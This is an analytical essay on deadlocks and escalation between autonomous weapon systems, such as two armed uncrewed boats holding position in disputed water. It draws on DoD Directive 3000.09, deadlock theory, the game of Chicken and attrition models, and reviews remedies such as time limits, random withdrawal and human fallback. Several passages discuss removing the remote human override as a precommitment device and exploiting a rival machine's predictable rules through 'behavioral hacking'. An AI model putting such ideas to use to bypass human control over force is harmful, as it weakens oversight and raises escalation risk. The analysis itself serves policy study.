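# Human intervention in standoffs between autonomous weapon systems: delay, lost communications and escalation

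## Autonomous weapons, human control and the meaning of deadlock

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a gun crew to react. As more of them are deployed at sea and in the air, two rival systems may meet outside open war, with orders not to attack and programming that prevents them from leaving. One answer is to have a person make the decisions the machines cannot. This takes time and requires a working communication link, and the rival state keeps making its own decisions in the meantime.

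The definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, and depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target. Under the directive, a homing missile that steers itself to a ship a sailor has chosen is only semi-autonomous, while one that picks the ship itself is autonomous. The 2012 edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists when it came out, had "human operator" where the current one has "operator". The change makes little difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

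Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for counting the targeting software as a weapon in its own right, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. An older description is more useful for understanding a standoff between two machines. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, pointed out that an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger it, so its user does not know the exact target, time or place of an attack beforehand. If those surroundings include a second autonomous weapon, each machine is part of what triggers the other.

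### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort weapons by where the person stands in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and attacking.

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone in use in Ukraine, works this way. A person selects the target, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike.

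With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that US warships carry against incoming missiles, is the usual example. The crew switches on its automatic mode and can switch it off. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, lists it with the Aegis and Patriot air defences among weapons that can choose and engage targets without anyone triggering each shot, under defined conditions.

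The same list includes Harpy-type loitering munitions, which operate with the human out of the loop. After launch, a Harpy circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source without anyone approving or supervising the attack.

These labels describe how a weapon is being operated more than the weapon itself, since many weapons can run in several modes. People also use them loosely. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* included a statement that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop, and its definition of an autonomous weapon plainly covers one that attacks without approval. The statement may mean only that a person launches the weapon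 and is accountable for its use, which is a much weaker assurance.

Human fallback combines these modes. The system patrols and reacts by itself, with a person on the loop or out of it, until it meets a case that its rules do not settle. It then sends a request to an operator, who is in the loop for that one question. The operator's answer is a remote override, a command, sent over a communication link, that replaces what the weapon would otherwise do. Every such design also needs an automatic default (hold, withdraw or attack) for when no answer arrives.

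In ordinary supervision, a human on the loop steps in because she has seen something wrong, whereas in a fallback the software has to detect that it is stuck and request help from an operator who may have been looking at something else. Elliot Winter, a law lecturer writing in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, reports a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of what experts mean by human intervention. Their answers ranged from an ability to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control "at all times". Winter prefers the strict end of that range. A fallback falls well short of that standard because nobody needs to be in control for most of a patrol.

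### Two boats in disputed water

Suppose two rival states each send an armed uncrewed boat into waters they both claim. The boats meet and stop 400 metres apart. Each has orders to hold position until the other has gone and not to fire first. The software implements these orders as three rules.

1. If the other boat fires, fire back.
2. If the other boat leaves, resume the patrol.
3. Otherwise, hold.

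With both boats holding, the third rule applies to each of them and its output is to hold, so running the rules again changes nothing. The pair has reached a fixed point, in mathematical terms, and will stay there until fuel runs low or something outside the rules changes. This is a deadlock, in which each of two opposing systems waits for the other to change its behaviour and neither will do so under its own rules. Neither boat has malfunctioned. Each program is sensible enough on its own, and the problem appears only when the two interact.

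The opposite failure is a runaway exchange, in which two systems keep reacting to each other and the violence grows faster than people can follow. A small change to the third rule is enough to create the conditions for one. Suppose each boat instead answers any approach by moving twice as far towards the other as the other has just moved. If one boat drifts 10 metres closer, the other answers with 20, and the next moves are 40, 80 and 160. Those five moves use up 310 of the 400 metres, and the sixth causes a collision. To prevent it, a person has to act within the first few moves. In the deadlock, people have more time, at least at first, to supply the decision the machines lack.

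The two failures are closely related. Under the original three rules, the boats can also get stuck in a second state, in which each fires because the other is firing. One stray shot is enough to move them from the quiet state into this one, and no rule returns them to the quiet state while both can still shoot.

A deliberate hold is also different from a deadlock, although the two look the same from outside. A government may want its boat to sit in disputed water for a week to mark its claim. Its officers could move the boat but choose not to, so an operator has nothing to resolve. The boat is deadlocked only if it is waiting for a change that its own rules cannot bring about. The rival can see that the boat is motionless but cannot see its orders, so it has no direct way to tell a hold from a deadlock.

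Escalation, meaning a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can begin from this position in two unplanned ways. Accidental escalation starts with an unintended event, such as a steering fault that sends one boat into the other. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that the other side takes as more hostile than it was. For example, an operator might order her boat 50 metres closer for a better camera picture, and officers on the far shore might read the move as the start of a ramming attack. Better engineering can make steering faults rarer, but it does much less to prevent this kind of misreading, because the boat did exactly what its operator ordered. Human fallback therefore does not by itself remove the risk of escalation, since the person who steps in may make the move that the rival misreads.

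### What the US rule requires of a weapon that is stuck

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 contains a rule close to human fallback. For both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, it requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

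The wording leaves gaps when applied to the two boats. It covers an engagement that the weapon cannot complete as intended, but the glossary does not define "engagement". Two boats that have not fired, and have orders not to, have arguably not begun one. If the rule does apply, a boat can comply by putting its gun on safe to end the engagement, but if it stays where it is, it remains in the deadlock. The rule sets no time limit for the operator's input and does not cover the case where the operator cannot be reached, though on a plain reading the weapon may not continue without an answer. That would at least rule out "attack" as the automatic default for an engagement that has already gone outside its limits.

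The directive also covers only part of the danger. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This covers much of what could cause accidental escalation, and the glossary lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The directive largely leaves out inadvertent escalation, because an intended manoeuvre that a rival misreads is not an unintended engagement.

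For many autonomous weapons, senior defence officials must verify before development begins that the design will end an engagement or seek input when it should. The directive exempts several classes of weapon from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vessels by selecting and engaging equipment rather than people. An uncrewed boat with a self-defence gun and a supervisor on shore would probably qualify. It would still have to meet the same requirement, but its compliance would be checked through ordinary acquisition channels.

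This wording, including the rule on operator input, may have changed or may be about to change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned against any revision that would shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement over force. He also raised the possibility that adversaries would manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, still treated the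 update as pending. No reissued text is known to be public, so the January 2023 wording is the latest that anyone outside the Pentagon can check.

### Where practice stood in 2026

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported on 1 June that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them had told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". This evidence is thin, since the article is a short digest of another outlet's reporting and describes only a debate. British opinion is also mixed. JURIST notes that Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of the Ministry of Defence's own science laboratory have called for weapons that require human input at specific steps of an attack. If ministers dropped the requirement, a British boat could lawfully have rules of engagement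 under which nobody looks at an encounter until the software sends a request.

The United States has gone further, at least in organisation. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic systems across the armed forces (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Under a memo of 30 November, the command is to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027, with a nominee for commander due by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet, and some of the powers Hegseth described may need legislation. Some of the services are already acting. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists Army orders to speed up the fielding of "autonomous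 fires", meaning artillery and missile attack, by the 2028 fiscal year.

Oversight has not kept the same pace. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and monitoring a product over its life is not the same as an operator watching a boat. Still, a human fallback depends on having staff and procedures in place before the first request arrives.

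Such systems are used most in Ukraine, and accounts of what they do by themselves conflict. Transformer wrote early in 2026 that no weapon there or elsewhere was fully autonomous yet, because people remained involved at some point in every attack. Semafor wrote a few months later that AI-guided drones could increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cut off direct control. Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions. A drone that picks its own target after a soldier launches it has had a human involved, but it is still an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. These drones also reverse human fallback. The person decides first and the machine takes over when it cannot reach the person, so the default is to find a target and attack it. That may suit a front line in open war, but a boat in disputed water with the same default would fire the first shot because it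 had lost its link.

No deadlock between two autonomous weapons is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that none has occurred. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has put through Directive 3000.09, and an encounter that ends without a shot leaves no wreck to investigate. The war in Ukraine is unlikely to provide examples, since drones on both sides are there to attack, not to hold position. Claims about deadlocks therefore rest on reasoning from examples like the two boats and on evidence from related cases: wargames, accidents with automated air defences, encounters involving uncrewed craft, and civilian robots that block each other in corridors and on roads.

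## How two autonomous weapons become stuck

Two computer programs can deadlock when each locks a file that the other needs. Each then waits for the other to release its file, and neither finishes. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, and the two boats in disputed water meet all of them: exclusive use, hold and wait, no forced release, and circular waiting.

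### The four conditions at sea

Exclusive use means that only one program at a time can have something both need. For the boats, this is sole possession of the disputed water. The water has plenty of room for both boats, so the exclusivity comes entirely from their orders, which tell each boat to stay until the other has gone. If both governments were content to share the water, the boats would not get stuck.

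Hold and wait means that a program keeps what it has while it waits for the rest of what it needs. Similarly, each boat keeps its position while it waits for the other boat to leave its own. UC Davis' *Four Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Deadlock* explains that deadlock could not occur if a program had to give up what it held whenever it asked for more. The equivalent at sea would be a boat that had to leave the area before it could press its claim, which few navies would want.

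With no forced release, a program keeps a resource until it gives it up voluntarily. Similarly, neither boat may fire first, and no coastguard has authority over both. The comparison with computing is weakest here, because no one has authority over two rival states in the way that an operating system has authority over its programs. An operating system can interrupt some programs and so break the cycle, which the University of Illinois' *No, you can’t always get what you want* gives as one reason why deadlocks are rarer than one might expect.

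Circular waiting closes the loop. Each boat waits for a boat that is waiting for it, so each is in effect waiting for itself.

Together, the four conditions make a deadlock possible but not certain, since the boats might never meet, or one might break down and drift off. All four are necessary, so removing any one is enough to prevent or end a deadlock. Human fallback removes the bar on forced release, at least on one side. An operator cannot move the rival's boat, but she can move her own, which ends the wait because there are only two boats in the circle. Computer scientists would class this as detection and recovery rather than prevention, because the designer lets the deadlock happen and then breaks it.

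### Why careful controllers stop short

Research on robots that share a floor explains how two moving machines get into a deadlock, which the four conditions do not. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) studies robots that each run two layers of control. A nominal controller steers straight for the robot's goal. A safety filter then finds the command closest to the nominal one that still keeps the robots a set distance apart, and sends it to the wheels. A robot is in deadlock when the filter's output is zero even though the robot has not reached its goal and its nominal command is therefore not zero.

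This definition distinguishes a deadlock from a deliberate hold. If a government has ordered its boat to stay still, the boat's goal is its current position, so its nominal and filtered commands are both zero. A stuck boat also has a filtered command of zero, but its nominal command is to move to its next patrol point. The boat's software can compare the two commands and use the result to trigger a request to an operator.

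Grover and colleagues proved that two robots will always deadlock if they meet head-on and each has its goal on the same line, beyond the other's starting point. Making one robot more aggressive does not help. The reason lies in the speed limit that the filter imposes. Along a straight line, their safety rule lets each robot approach the other at no more than

γ(d² − D²) / 4d

where d is the present distance between them, D is the safety distance and γ sets how late the filter brakes. Take a safety distance of 400 metres and a γ of 0.1 per second. At 500 metres, each boat may close at 4.5 metres per second. At 410 metres the limit is about half a metre per second, and at 400 metres it is zero. A more aggressive nominal controller asks for more speed, but the limit stays where it was. The boats therefore come to rest at the edge of what the safety rule allows, and the deadlock is the price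 of not colliding.

Under the same formula, the limit turns negative below 400 metres, so a boat with such a filter has to back away. If the other boat has no filter, it could push the first across the whole disputed area. This gives a government a reason to field a boat without the filter, or at least to make its rival think it has.

In a laboratory demonstration by Grover and colleagues, three small wheeled robots with these controllers stalled before reaching their goals, and someone had to intervene manually to free them. This was a small-scale example of human intervention under easy conditions, since one team owned all three robots and did not mind which moved first.

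Engineers can prevent such deadlocks by design when they control every machine. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, define a deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, every control input is zero, and none has cleared the conflict zone. They derive conditions under which no such state exists. Their method depends on a central controller that collects every robot's position and speed, and on a "yielding matrix", a table of numbers that sets which robot in each pair should tend to give way. A warehouse owner can fill in that table freely, but two rival navies would have to share live data and agree on who yields, which is the subject of their dispute.

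### Chicken

The game of Chicken is a standard game-theory model of a contest in which each side wants the other to yield and both fear a clash. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. The payoffs below come from Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, with the drivers replaced by boats. They rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the first number in each pair is State A's.

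| | State B withdraws | State B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A withdraws** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **State A holds** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

State A does better by withdrawing if State B holds (a payoff of 2 rather than 1), and by holding if State B withdraws (4 rather than 3). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, known as Nash equilibria, in which one side holds and the other withdraws. Each state prefers the outcome in which it holds, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which outcome will occur. A state cannot avoid the choice, because refusing to play amounts to withdrawing.

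When neither side knows what the other will do, the outcome depends on how bad a clash would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the numbers measure real gains rather than just ranking the outcomes. If State B holds with probability q, State A can expect 3 − q from withdrawing and 4 − 3q from holding. These are equal when q is one half. If each state holds half the time, both hold in a quarter of encounters.

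Now suppose the boats have no crews, so a clash is only slightly worse than backing down and the payoff for mutual holding rises from 1 to 1.9. At the new balance point, each state holds with a probability of 10/11, so both hold in about 83% of encounters. The exact figures mean little, but states withdraw because they fear a clash, so mutual holding becomes more common when a clash is less harmful.

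### Precommitment and the hidden steering wheel

A state can force the better outcome for itself through precommitment, which means giving up in advance the ability to back down so that its rival believes the threat. In the table, State A removes its own top row. State B then gets 2 if it withdraws and 1 if it holds, so a rational State B withdraws and State A gets 4. Georgiou adds that each success makes the next more likely, since a reputation for taking such risks makes later opponents more reluctant to stand firm.

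The method works only if the rival can still yield and learns of the commitment before making its own. If both states cross out their "withdraw" option, only the bottom right-hand cell remains. The two boats reached that cell without anyone choosing a confrontation. While the boats were still in port and had not yet met, programmers in each country loaded a rule to hold until the other boat left. Each rule would have worked well against a boat that could give way.

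A state could use an autonomous weapon that cannot retreat to commit itself in advance to standing firm, but it would struggle to prove that commitment to an opponent. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that a state can hardly demonstrate a commitment that exists only in software before a crisis tests it. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins because the other driver sees it happen. A state that automates its response also gives up its flexibility, but it gains little because it cannot show its opponent that it has done so.

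The argument was made about nuclear command and rests on reasoning, though researchers have since run experiments on automated nuclear threats. It seems, if anything, stronger for patrol boats, because officers on the far shore can see that a boat is not moving but cannot see the program controlling it. Even if the owner published the program, they could replace it overnight by radio.

Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, is the best-known real case. According to accounts collected by Horowitz and colleagues, officers were to switch it on during a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check for contact with the General Staff, the military's top command. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch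 authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker, who would make the final decision. To launch the missiles, they would fire rockets that flew across the country and broadcast launch codes to the silos.

The Soviet Union apparently told the United States nothing about Perimeter. This secrecy made no sense if the system was a precommitment aimed at Washington, since a rival cannot yield to a threat it has never heard of. Former Soviet officers said its purpose was to steady their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if retaliation was certain. Former insiders disagreed years afterwards about whether Perimeter entered service at all and how much of it was automatic, so an adversary could not have been sure during a crisis.

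A more public version would carry its own risks. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagined the United States replacing its troops in South Korea with weapons programmed to strike if enough North Korean soldiers crossed the border. To convince South Korea that it would not call them off, the United States would have to design the weapons to cut all contact with its commanders once an attack was triggered, deliberately removing the remote override. A software fault or a large military exercise could then start a war that nobody wanted.

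Human fallback, by contrast, keeps the option to withdraw, which protects a state from the worst outcome in the table when its rival has committed too. But a rival who knows that the boat will eventually be referred to a person for orders also knows that the person can order it to leave. That may encourage the rival to hold on a little longer.

### The price of waiting

In Chicken, each side decides once and the result is immediate. But two boats 400 metres apart can stay for days, and their governments can reconsider at any time. Meanwhile, each boat uses fuel, wears out and misses patrols. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which the side that stays longer takes the prize and neither side recovers what it used up by waiting.

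Suppose the position is worth V to the government that keeps it, and each government loses c for each hour it waits. Either may give up at any moment, and neither can predict when the other will. This situation is stable only if neither government can gain by staying slightly longer or leaving slightly sooner.

1. Staying for a further short time t costs ct.
2. If the rival gives up at a rate of r per hour, the chance that it leaves during that time is rt, so the expected gain is Vrt.
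3. The gain equals the cost when Vr = c, which gives r = c/V.

Each side gives up at a rate of c/V per hour, so the standoff ends at a rate of 2c/V per hour and lasts V/(2c) hours on average.

With V = 10 and c = 1, the average standoff lasts 5 hours. If the cost of waiting falls to 0.1, the average rises to 50 hours. Durations vary widely in both cases, with about one standoff in seven lasting more than twice the average. A lower hourly cost leaves neither side better off, because each still loses V/2 on average. Together they lose the full value of the prize on average, but over a longer time.

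The result applies to governments that can change their minds, but a boat that follows a fixed rule to hold its position never gives up. One alternative is to program the boats to withdraw at random moments.

The model gives an odd result when the two sides' costs differ. If one side pays 1 per hour and the other 0.1, the mean length of the standoff falls to about 9 hours, but the side with the cheaper boat gives up ten times as readily as the other, because each side's rate of giving up depends on its opponent's cost. Real governments would probably do the opposite. In another equilibrium, the side with the more expensive boat leaves at once because it expects the other to stay. This outcome seems more likely when both sides can see who is better placed.

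Removing the crew lowers c, partly because nobody on board needs sleep, food or relief. B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had already made 80-hour flights when Horowitz and colleagues compared them. They expected uncrewed aircraft refuelled in the air to stay up for several days, until engine lubricant ran out or another part of the machinery failed. But the endurance record they cite for a refuelled aircraft is 64 days, set in 1958 by a crewed Cessna 172 light aircraft. The case for expecting longer standoffs without crews therefore rests mainly on limits to what governments will ask of people, rather than on physical limits.

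Removing the crew also lowers the political cost. Leys contrasts the public outcry when Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in January 2016 with the muted reaction that December, when China seized a US Navy underwater drone. Two incidents are weak evidence, and they differed in more than the presence of sailors. Still, a leader whose boat has no crew faces no pressure from sailors' families to bring it home. Nobody has measured c for an actual standoff, so the drop from 1 to 0.1 is an illustration of the model, not an estimate.

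Fuel and battery capacity limit how long a standoff can last. If each boat can stay for 20 hours, about 67% of standoffs with a waiting cost of 0.1 would still be unresolved when fuel ran low, compared with about 2% at a cost of 1. These figures assume that the governments ignore this limit. If both know how long each boat can stay, the side with less fuel should leave at once, because its rival can outlast it. Governments therefore have an incentive to hide how much fuel their boats carry, and to send a relief boat before the first one has to leave. With enough relief boats, the length of a standoff is limited by the size of the fleet rather than by how much fuel each boat carries.

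Underwater craft are less able to hold out in a standoff. They cannot run an ordinary engine without air, so they depend on batteries or fuel cells and have to return to base. Some gliders draw energy from differences in water temperature and can stay out for months, but Horowitz and colleagues note that they lack the speed and power to keep up with a submarine. These gliders may therefore be unable to block other craft.

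### Why nobody can test the pair

A navy could look for deadlocks in advance if it had both boats. The robot proof relied on knowing each robot's controller and goal, but a navy knows only those of its own boat. It can test that boat against copies of itself or against a guess at the rival's software. Because a deadlock depends on both boats, however, a boat can pass every trial and still get stuck the first time it meets the rival's. If each side has ten software versions at sea, there are 100 possible pairings, and neither side can test any of them beforehand.

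Leys expected this uncertainty to persist. Both sides will keep fielding newer systems to stay ahead, so what they learn from a meeting between two older ones may not apply to the replacements. A fully predictable weapon would be easier to test, but it would also give an advantage to an enemy with a more adaptable one. He pointed to financial trading programs. Some people blame "flash crashes", which are sudden falls in price, on programs selling in response to each other's sales before anyone could notice. Those crashes are more like a runaway exchange than a deadlock, but testing one program alone would not reveal either.

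The type of software also affects whether weapons get stuck. Systems built from fixed if-then rules are easier to predict, but Horowitz and colleagues warn that they often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee. The boats' third rule, "otherwise, hold", is a small example because it covers all such situations. A system that learns its own tactics might avoid getting stuck, but it might do so in a way its commanders would never have approved.

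One of Leys's scenarios shows how a way out of a standoff can go wrong. China declares an air defence zone over disputed islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sends patrols through it. In the zone, a Chinese drone begins to harass a US F-35 fighter and its four autonomous escort aircraft. It comes so close that one escort's software classes it as an imminent danger to the F-35. The escort is too close to fire safely, so it rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness, and both increase their uncrewed and autonomous patrols in the area.

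Leys offers the scenario as an illustration and says it is loosely based on the Hainan Island incident of 2001, when a Chinese fighter and a US surveillance plane collided. It cannot show how likely such an event is, but it does expose a gap that a designer could easily leave. The escort had a reason not to shoot, but nothing prevented it from ramming the other aircraft. A boat under orders not to fire first could also ram another vessel if its software could choose its own manoeuvres.

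Leys concludes that autonomous patrols may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous", since no pilot has died and the public is less likely to demand revenge. This is an improvement only if the reduction in danger outweighs the increase in crises. If autonomous patrols tripled the number of crises and halved the danger of each, the total danger would still rise by half. Leys gives no figures for either effect, and they would be hard to estimate without a record of such encounters.

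Rivals can learn something about each other's machines by watching encounters from a distance. Sometimes they also get hold of one, as Iran did in 2011 when a US RQ-170 stealth drone crashed on its territory. Engineers can take a captured aircraft apart and perhaps recover some of its code. Even then, they have only one version of the software, and the aircraft's owner can use a different version on the next patrol.

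## Ways out that need no human

A navy can give its boat a rule for getting out of a standoff even if it cannot test the boat against the rival's. The main candidates are a fixed right of way, a time limit, random withdrawal and a mutual pause. If one of them works between rivals, the boats can end a standoff without an operator or a communication link.

### A fixed right of way

Under a right-of-way rule, one boat always gives way, for example the one that has the other on its right. This removes circular waiting, because the boat with priority never waits. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of robots that share tight spaces, describes a version in which robots yield in clockwise order. This version ends deadlocks, but it is somewhat less fair and makes routes somewhat longer.

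A right-of-way rule works only if both sides share it, agree on which boat it favours, and obey it. *GameChat* (2025) points out that right-hand rules assume robots will follow them even against their own interest. First come, first served and priority auctions have the same weakness. According to *LiveNet* (2024), most such remedies rely on cooperation arranged beforehand and often falter without it. States have agreed rules for preventing collisions between ships, but *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Chinese warships have repeatedly broken them in close approaches to US ships.

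Robots can also work out an order on the spot. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, give each robot a number z that adjusts its speed. Above zero, the robot speeds up along its path, and below zero it slows down. The number changes according to

τ dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(u h)

where τ sets how quickly z can change. The evidence h is positive if the robot is on course to reach the crossing point first and negative if it would arrive second, and it grows as the danger of a collision grows. The term −ρz pulls z back towards zero, where the robot is undecided. The gain u rises as z moves away from zero in either direction. When a collision is close, the amplification outweighs the pull. A tiny difference in arrival times then makes the earlier robot speed up or the later one slow down, which widens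 the difference. Once the robots are no longer on course to meet, they return to normal speed.

The robots exchange no messages and have no preset priorities. Sinhmar and colleagues nevertheless prove that, within stated limits on sensing and speed, the robots neither collide nor get stuck. But every robot runs the same method, which is a form of cooperation. An enemy boat could speed up early to arrive first, and the other boat would slow down for it. The method also leaves head-on meetings to a separate route planner. Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, used reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) to teach robots to get round each other cooperatively without sharing their goals. This relies on training the robots together, which rival navies do not do with their boats.

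A more basic difference between these robots and the two boats is that each boat was sent to stay in the disputed water. A right of way only decides who passes first. That suits boats crossing the same channel, since the one that yields still crosses a minute later, but a boat that yields disputed water gives up everything it was sent for.

A rule for deciding who may stay could require the visitor to give way to the host, but each government regards itself as the host. CNAS expects this problem in any clash near China's coast, since Beijing would probably believe that the incident took place in its own waters or airspace. A first-come, first-served rule avoids the question of ownership, but it rewards whichever state gets a boat there first and keeps it there.

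### A time limit

Suppose State A programs its boat to hold its position for six hours and then leave. This removes the hold-and-wait condition after six hours, because the boat can no longer stay in place while it waits for the other to go. State A can adopt this rule without any agreement or message. The drawback is that State B's boat is then the only one left in the area.

If both boats have the same time limit and start counting at the same moment, both leave. In the game of Chicken, that is each side's second-best outcome, and better than a clash. The two sides must agree on the limit and when the count begins, and each must trust the other to go. Each can also gain by cheating. If State B learns that State A leaves after six hours, it can set its own limit at seven. State A can then move to eight, and so on until both limits are longer than the boats' fuel will last.

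Even honest time limits can fail if the boats come back. Two boats that leave and return together will get stuck again, and could keep repeating this. Engineers call this livelock, meaning repeated movement without progress. Having each boat wait a different length of time before returning would prevent it.

### Random withdrawal

Randomness can break a deadlock between two boats that would otherwise keep making the same choice. Suppose that every ten minutes, each boat's software makes a random draw that gives the boat a 0.3 probability of withdrawing. The deadlock ends when at least one boat withdraws.

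1. The chance that both boats stay is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
2. The chance that at least one leaves is therefore 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.
3. The average number of rounds is 1/0.51, or about 1.96.

The deadlock lasts about 20 minutes on average, and only about 3% of encounters are still unresolved after five rounds. Like a time limit, the method removes hold and wait, but nobody can predict when. The boats don't need to exchange messages or agree on who has priority. However, the result is fair only if both sides use the same odds, and neither can see the odds the other has programmed.

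Each state has a reason to lower the probability that its own boat leaves. Suppose the water is worth 10 to State B, and State B loses 1 for each round it waits. If the other boat leaves with probability 0.3 each round, waiting another round brings an expected gain of 3, which is more than the loss of 1, so State B should tell its boat to stay. The table shows the effect of different choices.

| State A's chance of leaving per round | State B's chance of leaving per round | Average rounds | Only A leaves | Only B leaves | Both leave |
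|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If State B cuts its odds of leaving to 0.1, it keeps the water in 73% of encounters instead of 41%. If State A then does the same, the two sides are even again, but the average standoff is more than twice as long as before. If State B never leaves, State A loses every time, after a little over half an hour on average.

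### A rival who learns the rule

Designers of driverless vehicles have already faced the problem of a machine that always yields. If a car stops for every pedestrian, people learn that they can step in front of it, and the car may get nowhere. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a remedy based on a repeated version of Chicken. At each step, their vehicle chose at random whether to slow down. The chance of yielding rose as the vehicle and the pedestrian got closer, but only towards one half. Once one of them gave way, the other went first.

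Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first in 57% of cases and the vehicle in 43%. The vehicle therefore often got to go first, although the experiment did not compare it with one that always yielded. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a safety passenger could cut the power at any moment. Pedestrians behaved as if a collision would be about as bad for them as a three-second delay, probably because they knew the vehicle would not be allowed to hit them.

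The passenger had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. All three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger, and would have been less aggressive if nobody could have stopped the vehicle. Three cases are few, and a navy may not behave like pedestrians in a laboratory. Still, human fallback could have the same effect in a standoff, because a rival may push harder if it expects an operator to step in before any damage is done.

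The remedy also creates a risk of ramming at sea, because the vehicle held its ground only by sometimes refusing to yield. A government that wants its armed boat to resist being pushed has to decide how many collisions it will accept.

A rival can learn how an uncrewed craft behaves by deliberately forcing it to react and recording what it does, which a CNAS report calls "stimulative intelligence". The reaction reveals the craft's programming if it is autonomous, or the operator's training if a person is steering it. The report also lists programmed rules of engagement among the things states cannot readily verify, so a rival has a reason to test even the rules a government has announced.

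State B can discover a fixed six-hour limit in a single encounter, but it needs more encounters to measure random odds. If its boat stays put through ten encounters and records how long State A's boat lasts each time, the average will typically be within about one round of the true figure of 3.3 rounds. State B hardly needs this figure, though, because it can wait once it knows that State A's boat always leaves eventually. Each change to that boat's software gives State B a reason to provoke it again.

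Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". It requires no access to the machine's code. A rival could use it to move an autonomous boat out of disputed water, or to make the boat do something that looks like an attack.

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

A mutual pause is a remedy for a runaway exchange, but it does not by itself remove any of the four deadlock conditions. If two deadlocked boats have already stopped, a pause helps only when someone uses the time to change their orders.

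The usual comparison for rapid escalation between autonomous weapons is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* used the crash to warn of a "flash war", and proposed "human circuit breakers" modelled on the trading halts that regulators introduced afterwards.

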